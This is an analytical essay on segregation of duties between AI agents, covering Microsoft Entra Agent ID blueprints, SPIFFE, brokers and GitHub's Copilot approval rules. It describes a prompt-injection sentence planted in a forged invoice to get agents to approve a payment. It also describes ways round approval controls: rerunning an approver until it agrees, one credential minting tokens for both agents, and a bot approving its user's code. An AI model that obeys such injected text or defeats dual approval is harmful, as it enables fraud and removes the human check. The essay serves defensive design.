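# Whether separate agent identities under one orchestrator amount to real segregation of duties

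## What segregation of duties assumes and how agents can break the assumption

Segregation of duties is a rule in accounting and computer security that forbids anyone to complete a sensitive transaction alone, for example by both requesting and approving a payment. Banks and armies used it before computers existed, sometimes calling it the two-man rule. Security writers mostly call it "separation of duties".

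Companies can apply the rule to AI agents, which are language models that operate other software to do things like read a mailbox, change a database record or release a payment. One agent, the initiator, proposes a transaction, and another, the approver, must accept it before it takes effect. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) notes that Microsoft's published guidance already points to financial services, where one agent prepares transactions and another validates them. The two agents can have different accounts and still run under one program that starts both, writes their instructions and carries messages between them. It is then unclear whether the company has two checks or only one.

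Suppose a company uses two agents, I and A, to pay its suppliers. An invoice arrives by email, apparently from a known supplier, asking the company to change the supplier's bank details and pay into the new account. Agent I reads the email, updates the supplier register and prepares the payment. Agent A reviews the payment and approves it. Each agent has its own user account, and the payment system releases money only after I's account has submitted the payment and A's account has confirmed it. If the email is forged, A's review is the last check before the money goes to the thief.

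### Where the rule comes from

The idea entered computer security in 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder included "separation of privilege" among the eight design principles for protecting stored information in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They argued that a mechanism with two keys is more robust than a mechanism with one, an observation they credited to Roger Needham. The owner can put different programs, organisations or individuals in charge of the two keys, and then no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. Since programs can hold keys and neither key is reserved for a human, the principle as stated does not rule out a pair of software agents.

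Another of the eight principles, "least common mechanism", applies more directly to agents. Designers should minimise the mechanisms that several users share and all depend on. Saltzer and Schroeder gave two reasons: every shared mechanism is a potential path for information between its users, and it has to satisfy all of them, which is presumably harder than satisfying one. They recommended a library routine that each user can treat as their own over a procedure that everybody shares, because a user who distrusts the routine can substitute another and escape its mistakes. I and A comply with separation of privilege as soon as they hold different keys, but least common mechanism concerns what they still share, such as the program that starts them, the text that instructs them and the register they both read. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so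 a shared component is a reason to inspect the design but doesn't prove a fault.

Clark and Wilson's 1987 model of commercial data integrity made segregation of duties central to business computing. In *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, Li, Tripunitara and Bizri retell the model's main example, in which a purchase takes four steps: order the goods, match the invoice to the order, match the delivery to the invoice, and authorise payment. A company might require that at least three people carry out these steps and that whoever orders the goods never authorises the payment.

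Clark and Wilson's reasoning covers more than dishonesty. A computer can check that its records agree with one another, but it normally has no sensors to check them against the warehouse shelf or the supplier's actual bank. Their remedy was to divide an operation into parts and have a different person perform each, so that several people's separate contact with the world keeps the records consistent with it. On this view, A adds something to the payment only if it has its own contact with the supplier's real circumstances. Reading the first agent's records again does not provide that contact.

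The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later added the rule to its catalogue of security controls. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) lists it as AC-5, which requires an organisation to identify and document which duties of individuals need separation, and to define access authorisations that support that separation. NIST says the purpose is to reduce the risk of malevolent activity without collusion, and names account management, access control and identity management as the means of enforcement. All of these concern who can log in and what each account may do. The company with agents I and A can therefore quickly produce the expected paperwork, which is a list that contains "prepare payment" and "approve payment" and a permissions table in which no account has both.

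NIST's wording does allow an auditor to look beyond the two accounts. NIST warns that violations can span several systems, so organisations should consider all their systems when they write the policy, which would include a program that controls both accounts. It also describes the active parties in access control as users, or processes acting on behalf of users. I and A are processes, and if both act on behalf of the same finance manager, an auditor could reasonably count one user. A related control, dual authorisation, requires two authorised individuals to approve an action, and NIST suggests rotating those duties to reduce the risk of collusion. Rotation works on people because the next partner may refuse to collude, but rotating the approver's job among ten agent accounts that all receive the same instructions changes very little.

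### Counting users

Li and colleagues defined the rule precisely enough for a program to check. A policy lists the n permissions that a sensitive task requires and sets a number k, where 1 < k ≤ n. A system is safe under the policy if no k − 1 users together hold all n permissions, so that finishing the task takes at least k different users. For the payment, the permissions are "prepare" and "approve" and k is 2, so the system is safe if no single user holds both.

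Li and colleagues proved that checking such policies is coNP-complete in general, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast in every case. When k = 2, checking is easy because a program only has to compare each user's permissions with the list, one user at a time. It would clear both I and A.

The definition covers static separation, which is set in the permissions table. Dynamic separation uses each transaction's history to stop anyone who has performed one step from performing another. Li and colleagues give an example of why the history can matter. Bob orders goods, loses the right to order, gains the right to authorise payments and then pays for his own order, without ever holding both permissions at once.

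Designers of agent systems have begun to adopt rules of this kind. *ContextNest* (2026), a scheme for governing the documents that AI agents rely on, requires the principal (an entity to which a system grants authority) who publishes a version of a document to differ from that version's author. Running the check in the server's interface is sound engineering, because a misbehaving client cannot skip it there, but the check only compares two names.

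None of these definitions covers how a user reaches a decision. They assume that different users decide separately, which hardly needed stating when the users were people. A clerk who wants to control both steps must find a colleague, propose a fraud, and trust the colleague not to report it.

Li and colleagues describe a problem similar to the one with agents. Some access-control systems forbid a user to activate two conflicting roles in the same session. Li and colleagues point out that this does not enforce segregation of duties, since one user can do half the job in one role, close the session, then open another session in the other role and finish alone. The same description closely fits an orchestrator acting through the agent accounts I and A. The formal rule still gives the right answer if the auditor counts whatever can determine the decisions, rather than the accounts. The payment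 takes two accounts, but one shared component may be able to determine both decisions, and if it can, the separation between the roles is nominal even though their identities differ.

Jing quotes a blunter version of the objection from an industry analysis: a human cannot approve their own request, but "Agents can, by routing through each other." This claim is about what is possible and has no measurements to support it, and Jing's own experiments do not cover collusion among agents. It is also too strong as a general rule, because whether agent I can steer agent A depends on what connects them.

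### Orchestrators, accounts and service accounts

The connection is often an orchestrator, a program or lead agent that starts other agents, writes their instructions, passes them data and acts on their answers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes legal infrastructure for AI agents, lists several orchestration frameworks, including the Microsoft Agent Framework, LangGraph, AutoGen, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK.

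The orchestrator starts I by sending a language model a block of text containing a role description, a task, some data and a list of available tools. The model returns text, which may include a structured request to use a tool. The surrounding software executes the request and sends the result back to the model. The orchestrator starts A the same way, so I and A can be two calls to the same model, a second apart, with different role descriptions and different credentials on their tool requests.

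Those credentials make up the agent identity, the account under which an agent authenticates to other systems and appears in their logs. According to *AI Identity* (2026), only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, secret strings that give access to any program that presents them, and others let agents inherit human staff's credentials.

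A service account, an older arrangement, belongs to a program instead of a person. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) argues that the habit of giving agents a service account or, worse, a human's credentials destroys attribution. When an agent acts under an employee's credential, nobody can later tell from the logs whether the agent or the employee acted.

Separate identities for I and A largely fix that. If money goes missing, the log shows which account prepared the payment and which approved it. But being able to trace an approval afterward doesn't make it independent when it is given. *Five Primitives* also objects to safety checks inside an agent's own process, because one fault can disable both the check and what it constrains, and the same team modifies both in the same deployment, under the same pressure. The same objection applies to an approver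 inside the orchestrator's process, whatever account it uses.

An account's permission to approve payments also doesn't determine which payments it should approve. The paper makes a similar point about network policy, which can let an agent reach a payments interface without restricting the recipient or the amount. In the supplier example, the only fraudulent field in the request is the account number.

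### Two graphs

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe authority and information separately. Their review arranges the parties to an agent's action in five layers: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agents, the orchestrator, the sub-agents it starts, and tools such as databases, mailboxes and payment interfaces. Across these layers they distinguish two graphs. The delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom. The provenance graph records where content came from and where it can flow, and its nodes include instructions, retrieved documents, memory entries and tool outputs. They argue that the system should evaluate both graphs together at each tool call, to determine how much authority the agent has and whether the content that prompted the request should be allowed to trigger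 its use.

Surapani and colleagues built this vocabulary to analyse individual tool calls, but it also suits a pair of agents. In the delegation graph for the supplier payment, the finance director authorises a payment process, the company configures an orchestrator to run it, and the orchestrator passes the "prepare" right to I and the "approve" right to A. The graph has two branches, and neither agent holds both rights.

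The provenance graph for the same payment looks quite different:

1. The forged email enters through the mailbox, and I reads it.
2. I copies the new account number into the supplier register and into the payment.
3. I reports to the orchestrator that the supplier has changed banks and the payment is ready, and the orchestrator includes that report in A's instructions.
4. A, to be careful, looks the supplier up in the register and compares the account number there with the one on the payment. They match.

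The two account numbers match because agent I took both from the same forged email. Every path into agent A's decision about the account number starts at that forgery, so the agents are connected in the provenance graph although they are separate in the delegation graph. Agent A's evidence source is the register, the system of record, which agent I had already changed when agent A consulted it. Neither agent exceeded its permissions. A human approver with the same screen might make the same mistake, but might also remember the supplier or phone to check. Agent A has only the information that the orchestrator and its tools deliver.

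A forger can also add a sentence to the invoice telling any software that reads it that somebody has already verified the new bank details and the invoice should be approved. This is prompt injection, where an agent reads text in data and follows it as an instruction. Surapani and colleagues classify it as a way round authorisation, in which agents act on untrusted content from the tool layer with the authority of the human at the top. A mailbox belongs in both of their graphs because agents need permission to read it and strangers can write to it. If the orchestrator forwards the invoice to I and A, the forger's sentence reaches both agents.

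The delegation graph also provides less assurance than its two branches suggest. According to Surapani and colleagues, authority in a well-formed system only narrows as it passes down. *Law at the Speed of AI* similarly proposes a registry that records each sub-agent's credential as a child of the orchestrator's entry and narrows its authority at every step. This limits the sub-agents, but it also means that if agent I got "prepare" and agent A got "approve" from the orchestrator, the orchestrator held both rights. The test with k = 2 then fails one level above the accounts that the auditor examined. Giving the two sub-agents separate accounts does not prevent this, but a designer can avoid it by having the finance department grant A's right directly, or by allowing the orchestrator to assign a right that it cannot itself exercise.

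### The arithmetic of a shared fault

In an invented example, a company makes 10,000 payments, of which 200 (2%) are bad. A misses 10% of the bad ones. If A's misses are unrelated to whatever made the payments bad, 20 get through.

If 30% of the 200 bad payments instead come from a fault that also keeps A from detecting them, such as a false entry in a register that both agents read, all 60 of those pass. A misses 10% of the remaining 140, or 14. In total, 74 bad payments pass, nearly four times as many as before, although the agents, accounts and permissions table are unchanged.

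One fault that makes two supposedly separate safeguards fail together produces a common-mode failure. The form of the sum comes from reliability engineering, where the beta factor is the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables its redundant partners. Adapted to approvals, β is the share of bad payments whose cause also blinds the approver, and m is the approver's miss rate on the rest. The fraction of bad payments that gets through is then β + (1 − β)m. For the 200 bad payments, rounded to whole numbers, the results are:

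| Share of bad payments whose cause also blinds A (β) | A misses 10% of the rest | A misses 1% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 2 |
| 10% | 38 | 22 |
| 30% | 74 | 61 |
| 50% | 110 | 101 |

In the 30% row, a tenfold improvement in the approver stops 13 of the 74 bad payments that would otherwise get through. Removing the shared fault without improving the approver stops 54. The right-hand column also applies to a company that adds a second approver with the same blind spot, if each approver misses 10% of the other bad payments and those misses are unrelated. That company lets through 61 bad payments, while two fully independent approvers would let through 2. A β of about 11% is enough to double the losses of an independent approver with a 10% miss rate.

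The model crudely assumes that A catches none of the payments affected by the shared fault. If A caught half of them, the total would be 44 instead of 74. A harder problem is that nobody can determine β from a permissions table. Different authorship does not guarantee that β is zero either, as Knight and Leveson's experiment with independently written programs showed in the 1980s.

Ordinary testing can miss it as well. Suppose the company plants errors in a batch of payments, leaves the register intact and finds that A misses 10% of the errors. In production, where a forged email has changed the register before A looks at it, the miss rate over all bad payments is 37%. The approval log doesn't show the difference, because it records a submission from I's account and a confirmation from A's for each of the 74 payments.

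## Microsoft Entra Agent ID and what separate agent accounts secure

The approval log in the payment example lists two accounts, so it matters who can act through each. Companies keep accounts for their staff and software in Microsoft Entra ID, a directory service, and its Agent ID framework adds accounts for AI agents. Microsoft (2026) announced in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its product for overseeing them, since the launch in May. According to KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* (2026), every new agent built in Copilot Studio, a Microsoft tool for making agents with little or no code, receives an Agent ID, and customers can't opt out. A company that builds agents I and A there gets two identities whether or not anyone has considered segregation of duties.

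### How an agent gets its account

Every agent identity in Entra comes from an agent identity blueprint, a directory entry that serves as a template for agents of one kind. Microsoft's setup instructions, applied to the payment process, would go roughly like this:

1. A developer creates a blueprint called "Payment Agents" and names an owner, who manages it technically, and a sponsor, who is accountable for the agents.
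2. An administrator adds a credential to the blueprint. It can be a secret string, a certificate, or a link to a managed identity, which is an account whose keys Microsoft's cloud platform creates and replaces automatically. Microsoft recommends the managed identity for production.
3. The company's software uses that credential to have Entra create the identities I and A. Creating and removing agent identities is the only operation that a blueprint can perform in its own right.
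4. An administrator grants "prepare payment" to I and "approve payment" to A.

Each agent now has its own identifier, permissions and log entries, but Microsoft states that agent identities "don't have credentials of their own" and that the blueprint has authority to impersonate them. Microsoft's blueprint documentation says in one sentence that each agent has its own credentials, but then explains that administrators configure those credentials on the blueprint. Datadog's *Entra Agent ID* (2026), an outside analysis, confirms that Entra accepts credentials only on the blueprint. It also reports that one blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in each customer's directory.

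### One credential for both agents

When agent I needs the payment system, the software that runs it must first obtain a token, a digital pass that the payment system accepts as proof of who is calling. Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow* sets out the exchange for an agent that works without a signed-in user:

1. The software sends Entra the blueprint's credential, with a field naming the agent identity it wants to use, here I. Entra returns an exchange token.
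2. The software sends the exchange token back under I's identifier and names the system it wants to reach.
3. Entra checks that the exchange token belongs to I's parent blueprint, then issues an access token for I.

To get a token for A, the software repeats these steps with A's identifier in place of I's. The credential stays the same, so whoever holds it can submit a payment as I and confirm it as A without running either model. The payment system receives valid tokens from two accounts. Microsoft allows each agent identity only one parent blueprint, which protects A from other blueprints but not from the one it shares with I. If an auditor counts the holder of the blueprint's credential as a user, the setup fails the test with k = 2, because that user can exercise both permissions.

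Agent I would still have difficulty posing as agent A, because the language model normally has no need to see the credential. In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building and hosting agents, the hosting service carries out the whole exchange, and Microsoft says developers don't manage tokens directly. A forger who plants a sentence in an invoice would have to make I run code that reaches the credential, which is much harder than making it fill in a wrong account number.

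All unpublished agents in a Foundry project share one identity. An agent gets its own blueprint and identity only when the company publishes it, and the company must then assign its permissions again. If the company tests its payment process before publishing the agents, I and A still use the same account.

Both agents can also inherit permissions from their blueprint. An administrator can mark certain permissions as inheritable and grant them once to the blueprint's entry in the company's directory, and every agent under it then receives them. Datadog reports that inherited delegated permissions, which let an agent act on behalf of a signed-in user, take effect when Entra issues the token and don't appear on the agent identities. An auditor who compared only the entries for I and A could find them properly separated even though both could approve payments for a signed-in finance manager.

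The credential may belong to a software vendor instead of the company. Vendors can publish a blueprint for customers to install, and Datadog points out that a secret added in the vendor's directory then works for the agents in every customer's directory. A company that buys I and A under one such blueprint relies on the vendor to keep them separate.

### When Microsoft recommends separate blueprints

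A company can avoid the shared credential by giving I and A separate blueprints, but Microsoft's default advice would probably lead it to use a single blueprint. Microsoft's planning guide recommends one blueprint per trust boundary, an area in which the company assumes that a single compromise affects everything. Agents that share a runtime (where their code runs), secrets, files and a network fall within one boundary. The guide recommends separate identities for agents with distinct responsibilities, but doesn't count separate audit trails or memory as reasons for another blueprint.

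Microsoft's catalogue of design patterns includes a retail system with three agents, for store inventory, product comparison and supplier inventory. One team built the agents, which run in the same environment and have separate identities under one blueprint. I and A, working one after the other under one orchestrator, look much the same on a diagram, but none of the retail agents exists to catch another's mistakes. If the company puts I and A under one blueprint because they share a trust boundary, it has already assumed that a compromise of I reaches A.

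The planning guide does call for separate blueprints when a stolen credential must not give access to other agents. The design patterns apply this to an orchestrator whose workers run on different platforms or belong to different teams. Microsoft leaves customers to decide where their trust boundaries lie, so the company deploying I and A has to treat segregation of duties as a reason to draw one between them.

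Microsoft's general advice on agent design supports that choice. *Single agent or multiple agents*, part of Microsoft's Cloud Adoption Framework, is the source of the financial services example Jing cites, in which one agent validates another's transactions. The example appears under security and compliance boundaries, where Microsoft recommends several agents if regulations or policies require strict data isolation. Microsoft also says there that different security classifications need independent processing environments, which is a stricter requirement than having two accounts.

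The same guidance warns against assuming that distinct roles, such as planner, reviewer and executor, require several agents, since one agent can often switch between personas. This is reasonable advice for drafting a report, but using a single agent in a payment process would remove even the separation between accounts, so the company should follow the compliance advice there.

### What separate accounts secure

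Two accounts under one blueprint are still much better than one account for both agents. Suppose agents I and A share an account that can prepare and confirm payments, and the forged invoice includes an instruction to confirm the payment immediately. If I follows the instruction, the payment system accepts the confirmation. With separate accounts, the system rejects it even if the forger's text has completely taken over the model, because I's account can't confirm payments. The forger must also get the payment past A.

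An instruction in I's prompt never to confirm payments provides no such guarantee. In security advice published in July, Microsoft (2026) warns against relying on prompts in place of hard authorisation limits. It also recommends that every downstream system recheck the caller's role and scope on each call, without trusting the orchestrator to have done so. If the payment system does this, an orchestrator can't get a payment confirmed just by stating that A has agreed.

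Separate accounts also let the company give each agent only the permissions its task requires. Agent I needs the mailbox and the right to prepare payments, while Agent A needs neither the mailbox nor the right to edit the supplier register. Microsoft describes how permissions otherwise grow when a team gives an agent broad read access, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and adds more write access than the fix requires. An agent's email, file and ticketing permissions may each look harmless, yet the agent may be able to combine them in ways that nobody approved. Microsoft recommends giving an agent a minimal permanent role and adding extra rights that expire when the job ends.

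Separate accounts also help investigators, because the log shows which agent acted. For the same reason, *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission*, from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), lists a single service account used by several agents among the practices to avoid. Microsoft recommends that logs also record the role and scope in use, the user the agent acted for, and an identifier that connects the orchestrator's request to the tool call and its result.

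If agent A starts approving everything, the company can disable A's account alone. Agent I keeps preparing payments, which wait unconfirmed until somebody repairs or replaces the approver. Microsoft cites being able to disable one agent without affecting others as a reason to give each agent a unique identity. If several agents shared a secret, the company would have to replace it everywhere, and Microsoft's July advice describes revocation in that case as slow and incomplete.

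Datadog notes that because Entra keeps credentials on the blueprint, an intruder who gains control of an agent identity's directory entry can't add a new secret to it and take over the account. Entra also bars agents from many powerful roles, including Global Administrator, but not all of them. Separate accounts therefore substantially limit the damage from a fault confined to I or A, but they protect much less against someone who controls the blueprint or the orchestrator.

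### Giving each agent its own key

Other identity systems tie an account to a specific running program, or workload, instead of a parent credential. SPIFFE is an open standard for such identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes two checks, together called attestation. First, a helper program on each machine proves to a central server which machine it is on, for instance with an identity document from the cloud provider. When a workload later requests its identity, the helper identifies the calling process through the operating system and looks up properties such as its user ID or file path. It compares these with entries the company registered in advance and returns the matching identity document.

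Under this design, I's process has no parent credential that it could use to request A's identity. But attestation checks processes, so it can distinguish I from A only if they run as different processes with different registered properties. If both are model calls made by one orchestrator process, the helper finds the same properties for both.

Google Cloud's Agent Identity product uses the SPIFFE standard. Each agent receives its own certificate when the company deploys it. The certificate is valid for 24 hours and renews automatically, and the agent's access tokens for Google's cloud work only with that certificate. Google says that agent identities "can't be impersonated". In Entra, by contrast, the blueprint normally obtains a token by impersonating the agent, and Microsoft describes all its agent authentication flows as impersonation.

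AWS documents two arrangements. In the first, a parent agent can take on a sub-agent's role (its set of permissions) before calling it. An orchestrator allowed to do this for both I and A could use each role in turn. AWS recommends putting the parent's identifier in the session name so that the connection appears in the logs. In the second, agents communicate through AgentCore Runtime, AWS's hosting service for agents. Each agent then has an independent session, and no chain of roles connects them.

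Even with attestation, the agents still share the SPIRE server that issues every identity in its domain. An administrator who can edit the server's registration entries can have it issue A's identity to a different program. A certificate can prove that A's program is calling, but not who wrote the program's instructions.

### A broker between the agents and their tools

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) examines what an agent can do once an attacker fully controls its model's output. It considers a system well governed only if the agent still can't exceed the authority explicitly delegated to it. Dantuluri and Sundi both work for VotalAI, which sells LLM Shield, a product based on the same principles, so they have a commercial interest in showing that existing tools fall short.

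They defined four threats:

- An attacker manipulates an agent into misusing authority that it legitimately holds. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem.
- An attacker steals a token and uses it from somewhere else.
- Injected text leads an agent to obtain or use permissions beyond its task.
- An attacker compromises a sub-agent that holds more authority than its task needs.

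They derived eight requirements from these. Authority must be traceable to a human's grant, and each delegation may only narrow it. Tokens must work only for the program that received them and expire quickly, and keys must rotate automatically. Revocation must take effect promptly wherever the system enforces permissions, and a tamper-evident log must connect each privileged action to its chain of delegation. Software outside the model must make the authorisation decision. They say the whole standard depends on this last requirement.

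LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight requirements by default and were open to all four threats. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted stand-in for the model and inspected the code of the other two. None of the three is presented as an authorisation system, so the result mostly shows what developers have to add themselves. They also read the authorisation specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. It met one requirement fully and five partly. MCP restricts each token to a particular server, which gives partial protection against stolen tokens, but it doesn't narrow authority when one agent delegates to another.

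Their own solution is a broker, a program that every tool call must pass through. When one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a new token that covers only the sub-task, works only for the receiving program and soon expires. On each call, it checks the token's signature, holder, limits and revocation status without using a model. The broker blocked the four threats, withstood 11 attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds.

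The authors then simulated 2,000 random delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent with an unrestricted token could reach all 8,100. With the broker, it could reach only the actions in its delegated task, 1.5 on average. The size of this reduction is weak evidence about any real company, because the authors chose the number of actions and gave the comparison system one unrestricted credential for everything. The more useful result, which they also emphasise, is that the sub-agent's reach under the broker doesn't grow with the environment. They used no live model and have not released the broker, a prototype of about 160 lines.

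In one of their tests, an attacker who could present the victim's workload identity was able to use a stolen token. This result was expected, because their design assumes that the system can reliably tell workloads apart. It matters particularly for agents under a shared blueprint. If one credential can authenticate as both I and A, a broker that relied on those identities would have the same weakness.

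### What the broker cannot check

If the company installs the broker and limits A's authority to confirming the supplier payment, A can no longer read staff files or change the register, but the forger only needs A to confirm the payment. The broker verifies that A holds a valid token for that action and lets the call through. It can't determine whether A checked the new bank details with the supplier or relied on the orchestrator's message that somebody had already verified them. Tying the token to the exact recipient and amount would stop A from confirming a different payment, but A could still confirm the forged one as submitted.

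Dantuluri and Sundi state that their broker limits what an agent may do and on whose authority, while other systems control which data may influence an action. The broker therefore enforces the delegation graph but not the provenance graph. Its success against confused deputies has the same limit, since a hijacked agent can still do anything its narrowed grant allows. An approver's grant has to include approving, so a hijacked approver can still approve requests.

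Nor does the broker separate the people and programs that administer the agents. Three administrative powers can put both roles back in the same hands:

| Power over both agents | What its holder can do | How to divide it |
|---|---|---|
| Editing their prompts | Tell A to accept any payment that I reports as verified | Give A's instructions to a different team and deny the orchestrator the right to change them |
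| Minting their tokens | Submit as I and confirm as A without consulting either model | Use separate credentials, with different owners and runtimes |
| Starting and stopping them | Discard A's refusals and run it again until it approves | Have the payment system record A's first answer and treat a missing answer as a refusal |

An orchestrator that can restart an agent may be able to get a different decision from it, because language models can give different answers to the same question. If A misses a bad payment 10% of the time and its errors vary randomly from run to run, an orchestrator that tries up to ten times and keeps the first approval will get the payment through about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A's errors probably repeat to some extent, which would lower the figure. An ordinary retry function, written to handle network failures, could rerun A until it approves without anyone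 intending fraud.

AWS's *Secure multi-agent orchestration* warns about this kind of excessive control, listing permissions that let any account start, stop or modify any workflow as a common fault. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP03 Establish trust boundaries between agents* recommends that agents accept instructions only from authorised coordinators. This would prevent a compromised I from instructing A directly, but an orchestrator authorised to coordinate I and A could still instruct both.

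In Entra, some of these powers come with creating the blueprint. According to Microsoft, the blueprint's creator automatically becomes an owner and can create further agent identities under it without holding any Agent ID role, though adding a secret or certificate requires the Agent ID Administrator role. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an independent log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, notes that a company can also allow every user in its directory to create blueprints. Disabling a blueprint stops all its agents at once, and Microsoft recommends doing this in an emergency. For payments, disabling the blueprint is safe only if the process halts when A is missing. If a fallback releases payments that have waited too long, stopping A has the same effect as approving them.

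Separate blueprints with different credentials, owners and runtimes would prevent one stolen credential from producing both tokens. An administrator with the right to add credentials to any blueprint could still produce both. The company can reduce that risk by applying NIST's dual authorisation control to administrators, so that two people must approve any change to A's credentials, prompt or runtime.

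## GitHub's rules on who may approve a bot's code

GitHub, a code-hosting service, has had to decide when two accounts should count as one. A developer proposes a change by opening a pull request, where colleagues can see the new code before it is merged into the main version. If a project requires reviews, GitHub blocks the merge until a set number of other users with write access have approved the change. When that number is one, the rule is segregation of duties with k = 2, because one account must submit the change and another must approve it.

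### The bot that approved its user's code

GitHub Actions runs workflows, which are scripts that developers store with their code to test and release it. Workflows act on GitHub through their own account, the github-actions bot. In October 2021, Omer Gil and colleagues at the start-up Cider Security disclosed that a developer could write a workflow that made this bot approve the developer's own pull request. The Daily Swig, a security news site, reported that anyone with write access could give a workflow the permission it needed. The flaw affected even organisations that had not enabled Actions.

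Cider pointed out that the bot's approval counted even though the bot was not a member of the organisation. GitHub allowed the merge because the author and the approver had different accounts. An attacker who took over a single developer's account could therefore put unreviewed code into production.

GitHub accepted the report and paid for it, Gil told The Daily Swig. In January, GitHub (2022) added a setting that lets administrators stop the bot's approvals from counting. GitHub said this was to prevent a user from merging a change "that was not reviewed by another user", so it was treating the bot as a tool of whoever wrote the workflow. But the approvals still counted by default, because GitHub didn't want to break existing workflows. OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security, rates letting the bot's approvals count as a high-severity problem.

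In May, GitHub (2022) extended the setting to cover creating pull requests. Otherwise a developer could use the bot to submit a change and then personally approve it.

The setting is a blunt fix because it bars the bot from both roles regardless of who is using it. It is also incomplete. A security engineer at the online marketplace Mercari, iso (2024), showed that one person could still get a change merged when the pull request's creator, last contributor and approver were three different accounts. GitHub called this expected behaviour, and projects can prevent it by requiring two approvals.

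GitHub has a more direct rule for deployments, which put finished software into use. Administrators can stop the user who triggered a deployment from approving it, even if that user is a listed reviewer.

### The person who asked Copilot

GitHub applies similar reasoning to its coding agent, now called Copilot cloud agent. When a developer gives it a task, the agent writes the code and opens a pull request under Copilot's name. If GitHub required only that the author and approver have different accounts, the developer could approve the change even after dictating it almost line by line.

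GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says the developer can approve the pull request, but the approval "won't count toward the required number", and another reviewer must approve it. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* says this rule is meant to ensure an independent review before the merge.

GitHub has broadened the rule since the agent's preview. During the preview, it barred developers from approving pull requests they had initiated by assigning an issue (an entry in a project's task list) to Copilot. The later wording covers any pull request a developer asks Copilot to create. Developers can also start the agent from a chat, so they could easily have bypassed a rule limited to issues without meaning to.

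Under GitHub's older rule for ordinary required reviews, an approval counts if it comes from a different account than the one that submitted the change. For Copilot's pull requests, GitHub also requires that the approver not be the person who asked for the change. This extra condition matters only when someone acts through an agent, because a person who writes and submits their own code is both the requester and the submitter. When an agent is involved, GitHub judges independence by who caused the change as well as by which account submitted it.

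To apply this test, GitHub needs a reliable record of *r*. According to GitHub's *Application card*, the agent responds only to users with write access. Its commits (the saved changes in a pull request) name Copilot as author and the person who started the task as co-author. GitHub signs each commit, and each links to a log of the agent's session. GitHub's guide to governing agents also treats whoever triggered the agent as a co-author and first-line reviewer, and recommends a rule requiring an additional, independent review.

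### When Copilot approves Copilot's work

Copilot also reviews code, through a different bot account. GitHub previously said that Copilot always left a "Comment" review, which never counted as an approval. In August, GitHub (2026) extended its full automatic reviews to pull requests opened by Copilot cloud agent, which had received a more limited check.

Five days later, GitHub gave administrators the option to count Copilot's approval towards the required number of approvals (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain file paths. If anyone adds new commits, Copilot's approval lapses, as a human reviewer's would.

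The announcement makes no exception for pull requests that Copilot wrote. Unless GitHub blocks the combination elsewhere, a developer in a project that requires one approval could ask Copilot cloud agent for a change and let Copilot code review approve it. Here *w* is the coding agent, *r* is the developer and *u* is the reviewing bot. All three differ, so the bot's approval meets both conditions although only one person took part. The developer's own approval wouldn't count, even if they had read every line.

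This is still better than the 2021 loophole, where the developer's script could approve anything, because Copilot examines the code and may find a fault. However, GitHub says Copilot reads its review instructions from the branch that contains the proposed changes, so that developers can test new instructions before merging them. The developer can therefore influence the review by rewriting Copilot's instructions in the same pull request.

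GitHub's governance guide recommends requiring human review before changes to instruction files take effect. Copilot uses new instructions in its reviews before anyone tries to merge them, so this protection comes late, but it still means a person must approve the pull request that contains them. Excluding instruction files from the paths Copilot may approve should have a similar effect.

GitHub's advice is also more cautious than the new option. It recommends using Copilot's reviews to supplement human ones and warns that Copilot may miss problems in large or complex changes. Yet in August it removed the size limit on those reviews, which had been 300 files or 20,000 lines. When Copilot wrote the change, a project that counts Copilot's approval still needs a second person if it requires two approvals, but may not if it requires only one.

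### One automation behind two agents

The rule for Copilot refers to a person who asks for a change, but some agents run on a schedule or in response to an event. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes agents that run inside Actions and have documentation fixes and new tests ready when a project's maintainer wakes up. Someone wrote the workflow behind such an agent, perhaps months earlier, and someone else may have approved or edited it since. It isn't obvious which of them, if any, should lose the right to approve the agent's changes.

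A customer of the AI coding tool Cursor set up an automation to approve low-risk pull requests, but it couldn't approve those created by other Cursor automations. Cursor explained in a support forum thread, *Automation to auto approve PRs blocked for cursor pull requests*, that all its automations used the same GitHub account, and that GitHub doesn't let the same actor create and approve a pull request. Cursor said GitHub would allow the approval if the accounts were different, and that it had a request in its backlog to let customers configure this.

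GitHub blocked the approval because the two automations shared an account, and it would have allowed it if they had used separate accounts. The customer mostly wanted to merge minor documentation fixes without clicking a button, which is reasonable, but a second account would not add an independent review. Separate accounts limit what a hijacked agent can do, as in Entra, but here they would also remove GitHub's only sign that the two agents belonged together.

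Cursor also sells an agent for approving pull requests. In *Approval Agent won't approve Cloud Agent-created PRs*, Reid_Greer reported that this agent had refused a low-risk change written by Cursor's coding agent. Cursor's automated reviewer had found no issues, but the approval agent looked for a comment from that reviewer and didn't find one. Cursor treated the refusal as a fault, changed the behaviour and asked the customer to confirm that clean pull requests from its coding agent were now approved automatically. Cursor had supplied the author, the reviewer and the approver. A reply in the thread recommends GitHub's code-owner rules, which can require a named person to approve changes to sensitive files.

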